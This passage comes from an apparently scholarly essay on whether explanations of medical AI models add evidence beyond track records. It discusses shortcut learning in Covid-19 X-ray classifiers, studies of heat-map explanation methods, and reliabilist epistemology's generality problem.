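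The same paper answers the philosophers McCain and Poston, who think an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change as more evidence comes in. In their example, Sally and Tom watch someone draw five blue and five red balls from an urn. Only Sally knows that the balls would explode if the urn held unequal numbers of the two colours. If the next ten balls are all blue, Tom should revise his estimate that half the balls are blue, but Sally should keep hers. Roche and Sober reply that Sally's knowledge about explosions accounts for this, whether or not it also gives her an explanation. *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* (Lange 2023) rejects their wider thesis and argues that explanatoriness does have a special role. The middle position doesn't depend on who is right, because a dermatologist who knows that the classifier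 responds to the borders of moles has useful information either way.

Local testing can gradually screen off an explanation of how the classifier works in general. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on the dermatologist's patients, and suppose it has been right about k of the n patients she has tested. If she knew a, she would know the probability that the next output is correct, so the explanation can affect her confidence in that output only by changing her opinion about a. As n grows, her opinion should settle close to k/n, unless she had ruled that value out beforehand, and the explanation can change it less and less.

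This derivation assumes that the next patient comes from the same population as the tested ones, that the dermatologist knows the true diagnoses, and that she is asking about her patients in general. When these assumptions fail, even a large number of tests may not be enough:

- **Rare outcomes.** If one mole in 1,000 is a rare type of melanoma, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 contains none. The classifier could miss every such melanoma and still score 93%. She would need 10,000 patients to expect ten examples.
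- **Delayed answers.** If a model predicts whether a melanoma will return within five years of surgery, nobody can fully score its predictions until five years have passed. By then the hospital may have changed its treatments.
- **Untested conditions.** If the hospital is about to replace its cameras, results from the old cameras may not settle how well the classifier will work with the new ones.

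An example from Roche and Sober illustrates the problem of untested conditions, although they use it for a different purpose. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a gene might cause both the cancer and the desire to smoke. The observed frequencies could be the same on either hypothesis. But persuading people to stop smoking should reduce the number of cases if smoking causes cancer, and should not if Fisher was right. So even with perfect data on how often smokers have developed cancer so far, someone who wants to predict what will happen after people stop has a reason to care about the causal explanation.

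Grote and colleagues describe the view that explanations are at best an additional plausibility check if developers have validated a model on data representative of its future use and put the right external safeguards in place. The derivation supports this view only where such data exist. Without such data, an explanation still may not be the most efficient remedy. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* mentions that some researchers prefer instead to prepare the data better or detect inputs unlike the training data.

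### London's argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the relevant causes comparatively well. Medical theories are much less complete, and some plausible ones have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this theory was false.

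London concludes that careful testing is often better evidence than theory. He also thinks that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models will lead to deaths unless those models have another benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

This is a strong argument against strict explanationism, and even some defenders of transparency accept its main premise. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparent models are valuable to doctors but grant that people can establish a model's reliability by comparing enough of its outputs with existing data. Aspirin is like the classifier that got 186 of 200 local cases right. After a century of use, learning how aspirin works could hardly change anyone's confidence that it relieves pain. But this does not show that explanations add nothing when there has been little testing.

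The comparison with drugs may also be too generous to machine-learning models. Aspirin acts on chemistry that patients in different hospitals largely share, whereas a classifier may depend on the camera or a printed label. London acknowledges that drugs have a similar problem, because patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials and doctors must judge how age or other illnesses will affect a treatment. For models, he recommends testing on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, and using each model only for tasks on which it has proved accurate. The worked example suggests that people should follow this advice when they can do the testing. When they can't, the advice means doing without the model, and an explanation may help them judge whether that caution is worth giving up the model's benefits.

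London also doubts that knowing which features a model uses helps much. One model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance that a patient would be readmitted to hospital. A doctor who knows this still doesn't know what a negative test indicates or how it could be connected with the causes of readmission. In Bayesian terms, if she has no idea whether the association will hold elsewhere, she should consider it about as likely in a sound model as in an unsound one, so it should not change her odds that the model is sound. The printed label is different because she knows that it has nothing to do with melanoma and that her own hospital doesn't print one. London is right, though, that medicine often lacks this kind of background knowledge.

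*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, claims that even explanations that approximate a model can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate. If that is true, London's emphasis on the model's accuracy leaves out something important, because the decisions doctors make with the model affect patients. A hospital could test the claim by comparing doctors' decisions with and without the explanations.

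### Doubting a single output

A dermatologist who knows only that a model is right 95% of the time has the same confidence in every output, including the wrong ones. Lim and colleagues argue that a doctor who can see the model's reasons may be able to spot some of its mistakes. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In a variant, the model is wrong to associate the condition with the patient's ethnicity, and the doctor notices this and rejects the recommendation, even though the model is right 95% of the time.

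If the model were opaque, she would have to decide whether to defer to it without knowing why it disagreed with her. Lim and colleagues restrict their argument to explanations that closely match what the model does, and leave open whether such explanations are possible for the most accurate models.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes a similar case. A model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He receives a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a different input would have changed the output. It states that the model would not have rated his risk as high if he were not vegan. The pattern linking veganism to fatigue is sensible in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The paper concludes that this flaw in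 the pattern is evidence that he is among the 5% of patients the model gets wrong. The model's overall record does not make this evidence redundant. A long record on vegans with thalassaemia might, but few hospitals could collect one.

How much the doctor should doubt an output depends on how often correct outputs also have explanations that look wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she finds fault with the explanations of 40% of incorrect outputs and 5% of correct ones. Finding a fault then has a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of error. If the model is right 95% of the time, the odds of error are 1 to 19 before she reads the explanation and 8 to 19 after she finds a fault, which is a probability of about 30%. The output is still more likely to be right than wrong, and only a likelihood ratio above 19 to 1 would reverse that. But she has good reason to doubt it, and a 30%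 chance of error may justify a further test that a 5% chance would not.

The result also depends on the track record she starts with. In the original test of the mole classifier, 30 of the 110 "melanoma" outputs (27%) were wrong. Given that record, the same fault in an explanation would raise the probability of error from 27% to 75%.

A model can also reach a true conclusion for a faulty reason. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so Yaojun may well have a high risk of chronic fatigue, even though the model predicted it for the wrong reason. Discovering the flaw makes the prediction much weaker evidence that his risk is high, but it doesn't show that his risk is low.

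A model's reason may also look worse than it is. Lim and colleagues discuss a patient called Hal, for whom a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because he plays badminton. They suggest that badminton might be a proxy for an active lifestyle, and that the doctor could use the explanation to start a conversation about what Hal values. A doctor who rejected every recommendation with a strange explanation would probably reject many correct ones.

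Some errors are easier to find without an explanation. In another case from *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her finances is wrong. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it happened to include her ratio of debt to income. If the bank showed her the record, she could correct the error whichever entry it was in.

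Finally, the likelihood ratio depends on the doctor as well as on the explanation. Lim and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) as showing that explanations do not improve results when clinicians don't understand what the explanations imply. They recommend better design and training. A doctor who cannot tell good explanations from bad ones may find fault with correct and incorrect outputs equally often. Her likelihood ratio would then be 1, so her doubts about an output would be no evidence that it was wrong.

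## Finding features that only happen to predict the answer

In the worked example, an explanation method flagged 70% of the classifiers that relied on a shortcut, but that figure was invented. Experiments with real methods have had mixed results. Explanations helped researchers identify shortcuts in models that detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, but they have worked much less well for people who did not know what to look for.

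### How training selects a shortcut

Training a model f on n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) means searching for the settings θ that minimise the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far an output is from the right answer. This sum does not depend on why a feature goes with an answer, so a feature that comes from the disease and one that comes from the clinic's printer reduce it equally if they predict the training answers equally well.

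Suppose the developers trained the mole classifier on 10,000 photographs, including 1,000 of melanomas, and the printed label appeared in 800 of the melanoma photographs and 300 of the benign ones. A classifier that output "melanoma" exactly when it found a label would make 500 mistakes. If a classifier that used only the moles' borders would make 700, training would favour the label. A real network could combine the two features and make fewer mistakes than either rule, so it may rely on the label even if it has also learned something about moles.

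The developers then test the classifier on another 1,000 photographs from the same clinics. About 80 of the 100 melanomas and 30 of the 900 benign moles carry labels, so the label rule scores 95%, with the same pattern of hits and false alarms as in the dermatologist's test report. The developers could expose the problem by scoring the unlabelled photographs separately, because the rule misses every melanoma among them, but they would have to suspect the label first.

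Even that check is impossible if every melanoma photograph has a label and no benign one does, because the label and the diagnosis then never disagree. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this worst-case confounding. It arises when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where he was a doctoral student, that a system can then learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

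### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the networks were using shortcuts, so they trained similar networks and examined them. The figures below come from their 2020 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2021.

They assembled two datasets. Dataset I imitated the data that other groups had used. Its 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of images taken from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital. Dataset II was meant to be closer to ideal, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, but its negative images came from one hospital and its positive images from several, and the two groups of images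 covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. They report areas under the curve of 0.992 and 0.995 on the networks' own datasets, but 0.76 and 0.70, respectively, on the other. Since random ranking scores 0.5, the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%. The network trained on the supposedly better dataset also did worse on the other dataset's images.

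Such a drop can have other causes. Large networks might be especially prone to learning accidental patterns, but two simpler models did no better. The task might also have changed between datasets, because X-rays in publications probably show clearer signs of Covid-19 than those of patients who had merely tested positive. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

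They then used heat maps to find out what the networks were responding to. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives pixel i of an X-ray x the score

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where f is the network's output, x′ is a randomly chosen Covid-negative training image, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over both. In effect, the method gradually turns a reference image into the patient's X-ray and credits each pixel with its share of the resulting change in output.

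The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, whose style differed between the sources of positive and negative X-rays. Other maps highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

As a second method, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, but also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The changes showed how the positive and negative images differed, but not which differences the Covid-19 networks used. The researchers therefore ran the altered images through the Covid-19 networks, which reliably gave them the opposite diagnosis.

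The most convincing evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. The researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of Covid-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about even. For the positive image, they fell from about 22,000:1 to 79:1, so the network still diagnosed Covid-19. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's output more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive image's output more. In another negative X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the odds from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 118. These edits show that the features affected the output, but a few images cannot show how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from those features.

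The external test came before the search for particular shortcuts, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The researchers therefore did not need the explanations to discover that the networks did badly on the other dataset. But the explanations gave a reason to expect trouble at other hospitals that use different markers, including hospitals where nobody had tested the networks.

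They also questioned the performance that remained, because some shortcuts work in more than one dataset. For example, the position of patients' shoulders differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do well on the external test. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in the other dataset almost perfectly, which would help them wherever Covid-19 was more common in one sex.

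DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the networks used shortcuts. About half of the performance disappeared on external data, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts that also work on that data, but the researchers did not measure how much.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

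DeGrave and colleagues knew that the sources of their images differed, and the side markers were easy to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder situation, in which someone receives a trained model without knowing which shortcut it might use. Their three tasks were estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

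The researchers planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in the training images of one class so that they would know the right answer in advance. They then measured each model's "spurious score", the probability that it switches to the class with the shortcut when the shortcut is added to an image it had placed in another class. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

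They tested heat maps and two other types of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most affected an output. All three worked fairly well for visible shortcuts the user already suspected. Heat maps and concept activation did poorly with the blurred background, even for a user who knew about it.

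Heat maps also produced false alarms. The table shows how similar the maps of tagged images were to a map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. In each cell, the first figure is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a model that ignored it.

| Heat-map method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
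| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A useful method would produce a large gap between the two figures, but most of the gaps are modest. For dog breeds, the input-gradient maps looked slightly more like a map of the tag when the model ignored the tag than when it relied on it. A dermatologist who saw the printed label highlighted on such a map would learn little about whether the classifier relied on it. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms, but it can detect a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

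Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were warned that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. Among those not warned, the median rating of a classifier that did rely on one was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among those warned, only the group using concept activation rejected that classifier, with a median rating of 2.

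Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned, which is fair if working means leading people to reject a bad model. But participants' ratings suggest that the explanations had some effect. With SmoothGrad maps and no warning, people gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the classifier with the shortcut a 3, while people without explanations gave both a 4. Training-point ranking was less helpful, since people who used it gave both classifiers a 3.

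Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that the earlier similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy example, they compared ideal heat maps with maps of pure noise. On the measure meant to show whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished them.

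Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human user with a second classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to recognise which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on the remaining models. Guessing would be right half the time. With heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. With training-point ranking, it was right 89%, 88% and 80% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues concluded that explanations often contain information about shortcuts that people can't see.

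This answers part of the objection. If the classifier's errors are equally common for both kinds of model, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, close to the invented ratio for a flag in the worked example. But the images showed simple shapes, and the classifier had learned from models with the same planted shortcut, so somebody had to know about the shortcut to build the detector. A hospital that had never thought about printed labels could not train a detector for them this way.

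These results are compatible with those of DeGrave and colleagues, who had reasons to suspect a shortcut, looked for visible features and confirmed them by editing images. But the results count against DeGrave and colleagues' recommendation that explainable AI be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, if a hospital would satisfy it by looking at some heat maps and finding nothing odd. The types of explanation Adebayo and colleagues tested date from 2018 or earlier, so their results do not settle what newer methods can do.

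Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", networks that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) uses automated tools to summarise large collections of X-rays and pick out images for people to check. It also warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning. These checks can show that a shortcut was available to a model, but not whether the model uses it.

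Another approach is to search a model's internal variables and switch off the ones that cause trouble. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates images. Setting certain variables to zero made trees disappear from its pictures. Other variables produced faults such as greyish-violet smudges, and setting those to zero improved the pictures. Researchers could try the same on a classifier that uses a shortcut, but they would have to recognise which variables to switch off. A smudge on a picture of a bedroom is obviously a fault, but researchers might overlook a variable that responds to slight blurring.

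### From the feature to a prediction of failure

Suppose researchers have established beyond doubt that a model uses some feature F. To conclude that it will be less accurate at a new hospital, they need an argument such as this:

1. The model's output depends heavily on F.
2. At the new hospital, F does not go with the right answer as it did in the training data.
3. Nothing else that the model uses makes up for the difference.
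4. Therefore, the model will be less accurate at the new hospital.

An explanation can support the first premise, and a very complete one might support the third. The second premise is about the hospital and its patients, so even a perfect explanation of the model's computation would not establish it.

The mole classifier shows how much depends on this premise, because its accuracy can change while the correct explanation of it stays the same. Suppose it outputs "melanoma" exactly when it finds a printed label, and one patient in ten has a melanoma. At a hospital that labels photographs as the original clinics did, it will be right 95% of the time. At a hospital with no labels, it will be right 90% of the time but miss every melanoma. If staff label half of all photographs at random, its accuracy will be 50%, and if they label all the melanomas and nothing else, it will be 100%.

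The second premise can be false even when a feature is medically irrelevant, though people often leave it unstated because it seems obvious for features such as printed labels or the style of side markers. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks relied on shoulder position, which has nothing to do with the virus. But shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so it would be wrong to infer that relying on it must have hurt the networks on the external data.

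Age is less clear-cut. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts Are Bad Even for AI*, DeGrave considers a system that judges from an X-ray that someone is elderly and infers that Covid-19 is more likely. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", because the disease was more common in older patients, but warns that it could lead to an inappropriate diagnosis. The system's accuracy at another hospital depends on whether age and infection are related in the same way there. Even if they are, and the system is accurate for patients overall, it may do badly with young patients who have Covid-19 and old patients who do not.

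Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses the Covid-19 networks to argue that knowledge requires more than reliability, because an output based on the wrong feature may be true by luck. But an argument about whether the model will be accurate still needs the second premise.

### Features that people do not recognise

The second premise is hardest to assess when nobody knows what the feature is. Researchers call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. Boge describes an opposite problem, "Actually Smart Hans", in which a network trained on a huge and poorly understood dataset succeeds by using features that still predict the answer in new cases. But people cannot easily recognise these features, and may have no concept for them.

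Boge thinks that networks can do this because they develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that serve some of the functions of concepts in human reasoning without being concepts. One of his main examples is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were within experimental accuracy for two-thirds of the test cases. Boge quotes a staff member at Foldit, a protein-folding project, who said that AlphaFold had improved predictions without directly increasing people's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. Boge also cites particle physics research suggesting that networks can work out complex physical quantities from simpler measurements.

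Boge worries that successful prediction may outpace scientific understanding. His problem also matters for the inference to unreliability. Suppose an explanation shows the mole classifier responding to a faint texture in the skin around the mole, and no dermatologist knows what the texture is. It might be an early effect of melanoma that nobody has noticed, or it might come from the lens of one clinic's camera. The heat map could look the same in both cases. As with London's example of the negative cocaine test, the map gives the dermatologist no reason to change her confidence unless such features are more common in unsound classifiers than in sound ones.

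It would therefore be a mistake to assume that an unfamiliar feature is a shortcut. A hospital that accepted only classifiers whose features its doctors recognised would avoid some bad ones, but it would also reject any that relied on a previously unknown sign of melanoma. Whether the policy made its diagnoses more accurate would depend on how common each kind of classifier is. Boge argues that such features are possible and gives examples that suggest they exist, but he does not estimate how often networks rely on them.

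An explanation can still give researchers something to investigate. They could photograph the same moles with several cameras to see whether the texture remains, or ask a pathologist to examine the skin where it appears. If the texture disappeared with a different camera, that would be evidence for the second premise, while finding it with every camera, and more often around melanomas than benign moles, would be evidence against that premise.

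They could also check whether the texture correlates with melanoma among patients at the new hospital, but they would need those patients' true diagnoses. With enough of those, they could test the classifier directly. An explanation is most useful when the feature is easier to check than the correctness of the outputs. The dermatologist can learn whether her hospital prints labels by looking at one photograph, without waiting for biopsies, but there may be no such quick check for an unfamiliar texture.

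### Flags and clean results

When an explanation method flags a feature, that is evidence that the model uses it, though the results of Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this evidence is weak for some heat maps. Editing the feature and seeing how the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, provides much better evidence. The dermatologist then needs to know how the feature relates to melanoma among her patients. If she knows that it won't predict melanoma as well among them, she can predict that the classifier will do worse, and perhaps for which patients. If she doesn't know, she has a reason to test the classifier where the feature is absent or unusual, but not yet a reason to expect it to fail there.

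A clean result is evidence only against shortcuts that the method would probably have revealed. The worked example treated all shortcuts alike. Suppose instead that half of the 30% probability of a shortcut belongs to visible ones, such as printed labels, and half to ones that people cannot see, such as slight blurring. The method flags 70% of classifiers with a visible shortcut, but only 20% of those with an invisible one, the same as its false alarm rate. After a clean result, the dermatologist's probability for a visible shortcut falls from 15% to about 6%, but her probability for an invisible one rises slightly, from 15% to about 17%. The total is about 23%, compared with 14% in the original example.

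## Carrying a track record over to new cases

Suppose another model looks for tumours in lung scans. Its developers tested it on 1,000 scans, 900 from machine A and 100 from an older machine B. It classified 882 of the A scans (98%) and 68 of the B scans (68%) correctly, 950 in total, or 95%. A clinic that wants to use the model takes 40% of its scans with machine A and 60% with machine B. If the model's accuracy for each machine stays the same there, it will classify 80% of the clinic's scans correctly (0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 68%).

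The model is the same in both places, and its developers reported the test honestly. When a doctor at the clinic reads an output about a machine B scan, she could describe it as an output of this model (95%), an output of this model at this clinic (80%) or an output of this model about a machine B scan (68%). A reliabilist has to decide which of these rates measures the output's reliability.

### The generality problem

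This is the generality problem again, which arose for the mole classifier because it was right 95% of the time overall but only 73% of the time when it output "melanoma". *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the classic statement of it. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that a maple is near the house. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain that caused this belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only types of process have success rates, and the sequence belongs to countless types, such as forming a belief by sight, judging a tree's species from the shape of a leaf, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). Some of these types are far more reliable than others.

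Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must choose the relevant type by a general principle, so that nobody can pick whichever type gives the verdict they want. Its verdicts must be plausible. It must also remain reliabilist, which rules out sorting beliefs by whether they are based on adequate evidence. They call the prospects of meeting all three "worse than bleak".

If the doctor uses the narrowest description available, justification becomes the same thing as truth. A similar proposal by the philosopher James Beebe has this problem. On his view, a factor F is statistically relevant if the probability of a true output given F differs from the probability without it, and the relevant type is the broadest one that no such factor can divide further. The choice of machine is statistically relevant, so outputs about B scans form a type of their own. But some description,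 however contrived, fits all 32 of the model's errors on B scans and none of its successes. Dividing the scans by that description leaves one type with only true outputs and another with only false ones, so every true belief would come from a perfectly reliable type and count as justified.

### Buijsman's range of similar cases

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, accepts that objection to Beebe. He instead keeps the type broad ("believing what this AI system outputs") and measures its reliability over only some of its cases.

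Buijsman starts from the fact that almost any machine-learning model is unreliable over all possible inputs, since most possible images are meaningless static. Restricting the inputs to realistic images does not help enough. He cites an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues in which an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, for example labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Yet he thinks people can plainly get justified beliefs from such models in ordinary use. If so, a model's errors on unusual poses should not count against every output.

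Buijsman limits the range by content and by input. If the model outputs "hammer", the relevant cases are those in which it outputs "hammer" and those in which "hammer" would have been correct, so that hammers it missed also count. The inputs must also be similar to the actual one. One distance measure he mentions compares inputs x and x′ feature by feature:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ,

where mₖ reflects how much feature k usually varies. Dividing by mₖ means that a difference of ten counts for much more in years of age than in pounds of income. Only plausible changes to the input are relevant, so a test of face recognition need not include faces with a third eye.

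He illustrates the result with systems that classify faces by gender. They were right about 99% of the time for white men, but one was right only 65.3% of the time for the group on which it did worst. Buijsman finds it plausible that a user is justified in believing the outputs about white men, even though the system does not justify beliefs about everyone. For the lung model, his account suggests judging an output about a B scan mainly by other B scans. The rate is then about 68%, whatever the clinic's mix of machines. This seems the right figure for a doctor with a particular B scan in front of her. The 80% figure is how often the clinic should expect the model to be right overall if it adopts it.

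The result depends heavily on the distance measure, though. Compared pixel by pixel, an A scan and a B scan of the same patient may be closer to each other than A scans of two different patients. The range for a B scan would then include many A scans, and the model would look more reliable than it is. An explanation could help to correct this. If researchers found that the model responds to sharp edges, and machine B blurs edges, they would have a reason to give sharpness more weight in the measure. Buijsman requires people to choose the range without first looking at where the process succeeds. Using the explanation in this way meets that requirement, because researchers can know what a model responds to without knowing whether its outputs are right.

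Buijsman adds that reliability over the range must not be accidental. The philosophers David Henderson and Terence Horgan imagine Fortuna, who saw her first barn yesterday and now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is in a region where all the yellow buildings are barns and many buildings of other colours are fakes, so her method works there only by luck. Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental reliability for later work, but suggests that a model's reliability is not accidental when its training made it reliable.

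Training alone can't exclude shortcuts, because training made the mole classifier rely on printed labels. The limits on the range do more to exclude them. Removing the label from a photograph is a small change, and a plausible one because many hospitals print no labels. If the classifier stops outputting "melanoma" when the label is gone, it will be wrong in many cases close to the actual one.

### Typing a process by its algorithm

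Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, offers a solution that seems to give explanation a larger role. He holds that two belief-forming processes belong to the same type if and only if they follow the same complete algorithm with the same parameter values. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. For example, looking up the product of two numbers in a table, adding repeatedly, and working through the digits as taught at school are different algorithms that give the same answer.

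A parameter is a psychological variable, such as attention or the contrast of the image on the retina, that affects how the algorithm runs and appears in a psychological law. Parameters allow Lyons to count seeing in poor light as a different process from seeing in daylight, even if the brain uses the same algorithm for both. They also prevent the endless splitting of types that defeats Beebe's proposal. No psychological law concerns Tuesdays, and whether a belief is true has no effect on the processing that led to it, so Lyons can't use either to split a type.

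To tell whether two tasks use the same algorithm, Lyons asks whether damage to the underlying mechanism could remove one ability and leave the other. If nobody could lose the ability to recognise dogs without also losing the ability to recognise cats, the two tasks do not require separate algorithms.

This theory is about mental processes. Buijsman applies it to someone who believes whatever an AI system outputs and finds a single broad type of process, because the user thinks the same way whether the inputs are good or bad. For example, a doctor who reads the word "tumour" on a screen processes it the same way whichever machine produced the scan. But computational reliabilism places the reliable process in the algorithm rather than in the doctor's mind, so its supporters could try Lyons's test on the model.

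At the lowest level of description, there is again one algorithm, since the network performs the same arithmetic on every scan. A mechanistic explanation might describe the computation more informatively. Suppose one group of internal variables detects round spots and another detects diffuse shadows. If switching off the spot detector ruined the model's accuracy on A scans but not on B scans, and switching off the shadow detector did the reverse, Lyons's test would suggest two algorithms, each with its own track record. If the spot detector handled both kinds of scan, sharpness might still count as a parameter, much as poor light does for human vision.

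Such a division would be principled, as Conee and Feldman require, because it would depend on how the model works and not on which success rate someone prefers. But it would be hard to carry out. Lyons can leave the choice of parameters to psychologists, who have spent decades looking for laws of attention and memory, but research on the mechanisms of neural networks is much younger. Grote and colleagues call the mechanistic approach promising for judging whether a model's procedure is reliable, but doubt that it will be ready soon.

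Even a complete mechanistic explanation could not determine the reference class, the group of cases whose success rate counts. Lyons himself separates the type of process from the type of environment and holds that reliability depends on both. The mole classifier that looked only for printed labels followed the same algorithm at every hospital but was more accurate at some than at others. An explanation can show which past cases the model handled in the same way as the new one, but not whether that method will work in the new case.

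### From a mechanism to a new clinic

The estimate of 80% for the clinic with many B scans required only the success rates for the two machines and the share of scans from each, not an explanation of the model. Economists use a similar method to predict how a policy will work in a new population. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that populations can differ in how common a relevant factor is, in how strongly it affects the outcome, or in the basic structure of the mechanism. Adjusting for how common the factor is works only if there are no relevant differences in the other two respects. In his example, supplementary lessons make schooling more effective in one population but less effective in another, where classmates stigmatise the pupils who need them. Adjusting for the number of supplementary lessons would then move the prediction in the wrong direction.

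The clinic's estimate could fail for similar reasons. Its machine B might be in worse repair than the one that supplied the test scans, which would make 68% too high. The method produces no estimate for a clinic that uses a machine C from which the developers had no scans.

A mechanistic explanation might supply one. A lung scan is a stack of images, each showing a slice of the lung. Suppose researchers find that the model detects tumours by locating round spots with sharp edges. They merge the thin slices of some A scans into thicker ones and find that the model remains accurate until the slices exceed 2 mm. Machine A takes slices of 1 mm, machine B of 5 mm and machine C of 1.5 mm. Someone could then argue:

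1. The spot-detecting mechanism produced the model's successes on A scans.
2. The same mechanism operates when the model reads scans from machine C.
3. The conditions that the mechanism needs in order to give right answers hold at the clinic with machine C.
4. Therefore, the model will probably be about as accurate there as it was on A scans.

We would therefore expect about 98% instead of 68% for a machine with no track record. But any of the premises could be false. Researchers can switch the mechanism off to test whether it produced the past successes. If the model still finds the tumours, something else was responsible. The mechanism may also fail to operate on C scans, even though the network is the same. Machine C might add a grainy pattern that activates other variables, and these could override the spot detector. The mechanism's reliability also depends on the patients, not just the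 machine. In a region where healed infections often leave round spots on the lungs, a model that looked for spots would raise more false alarms however thin the slices were.

### The extrapolator's circle

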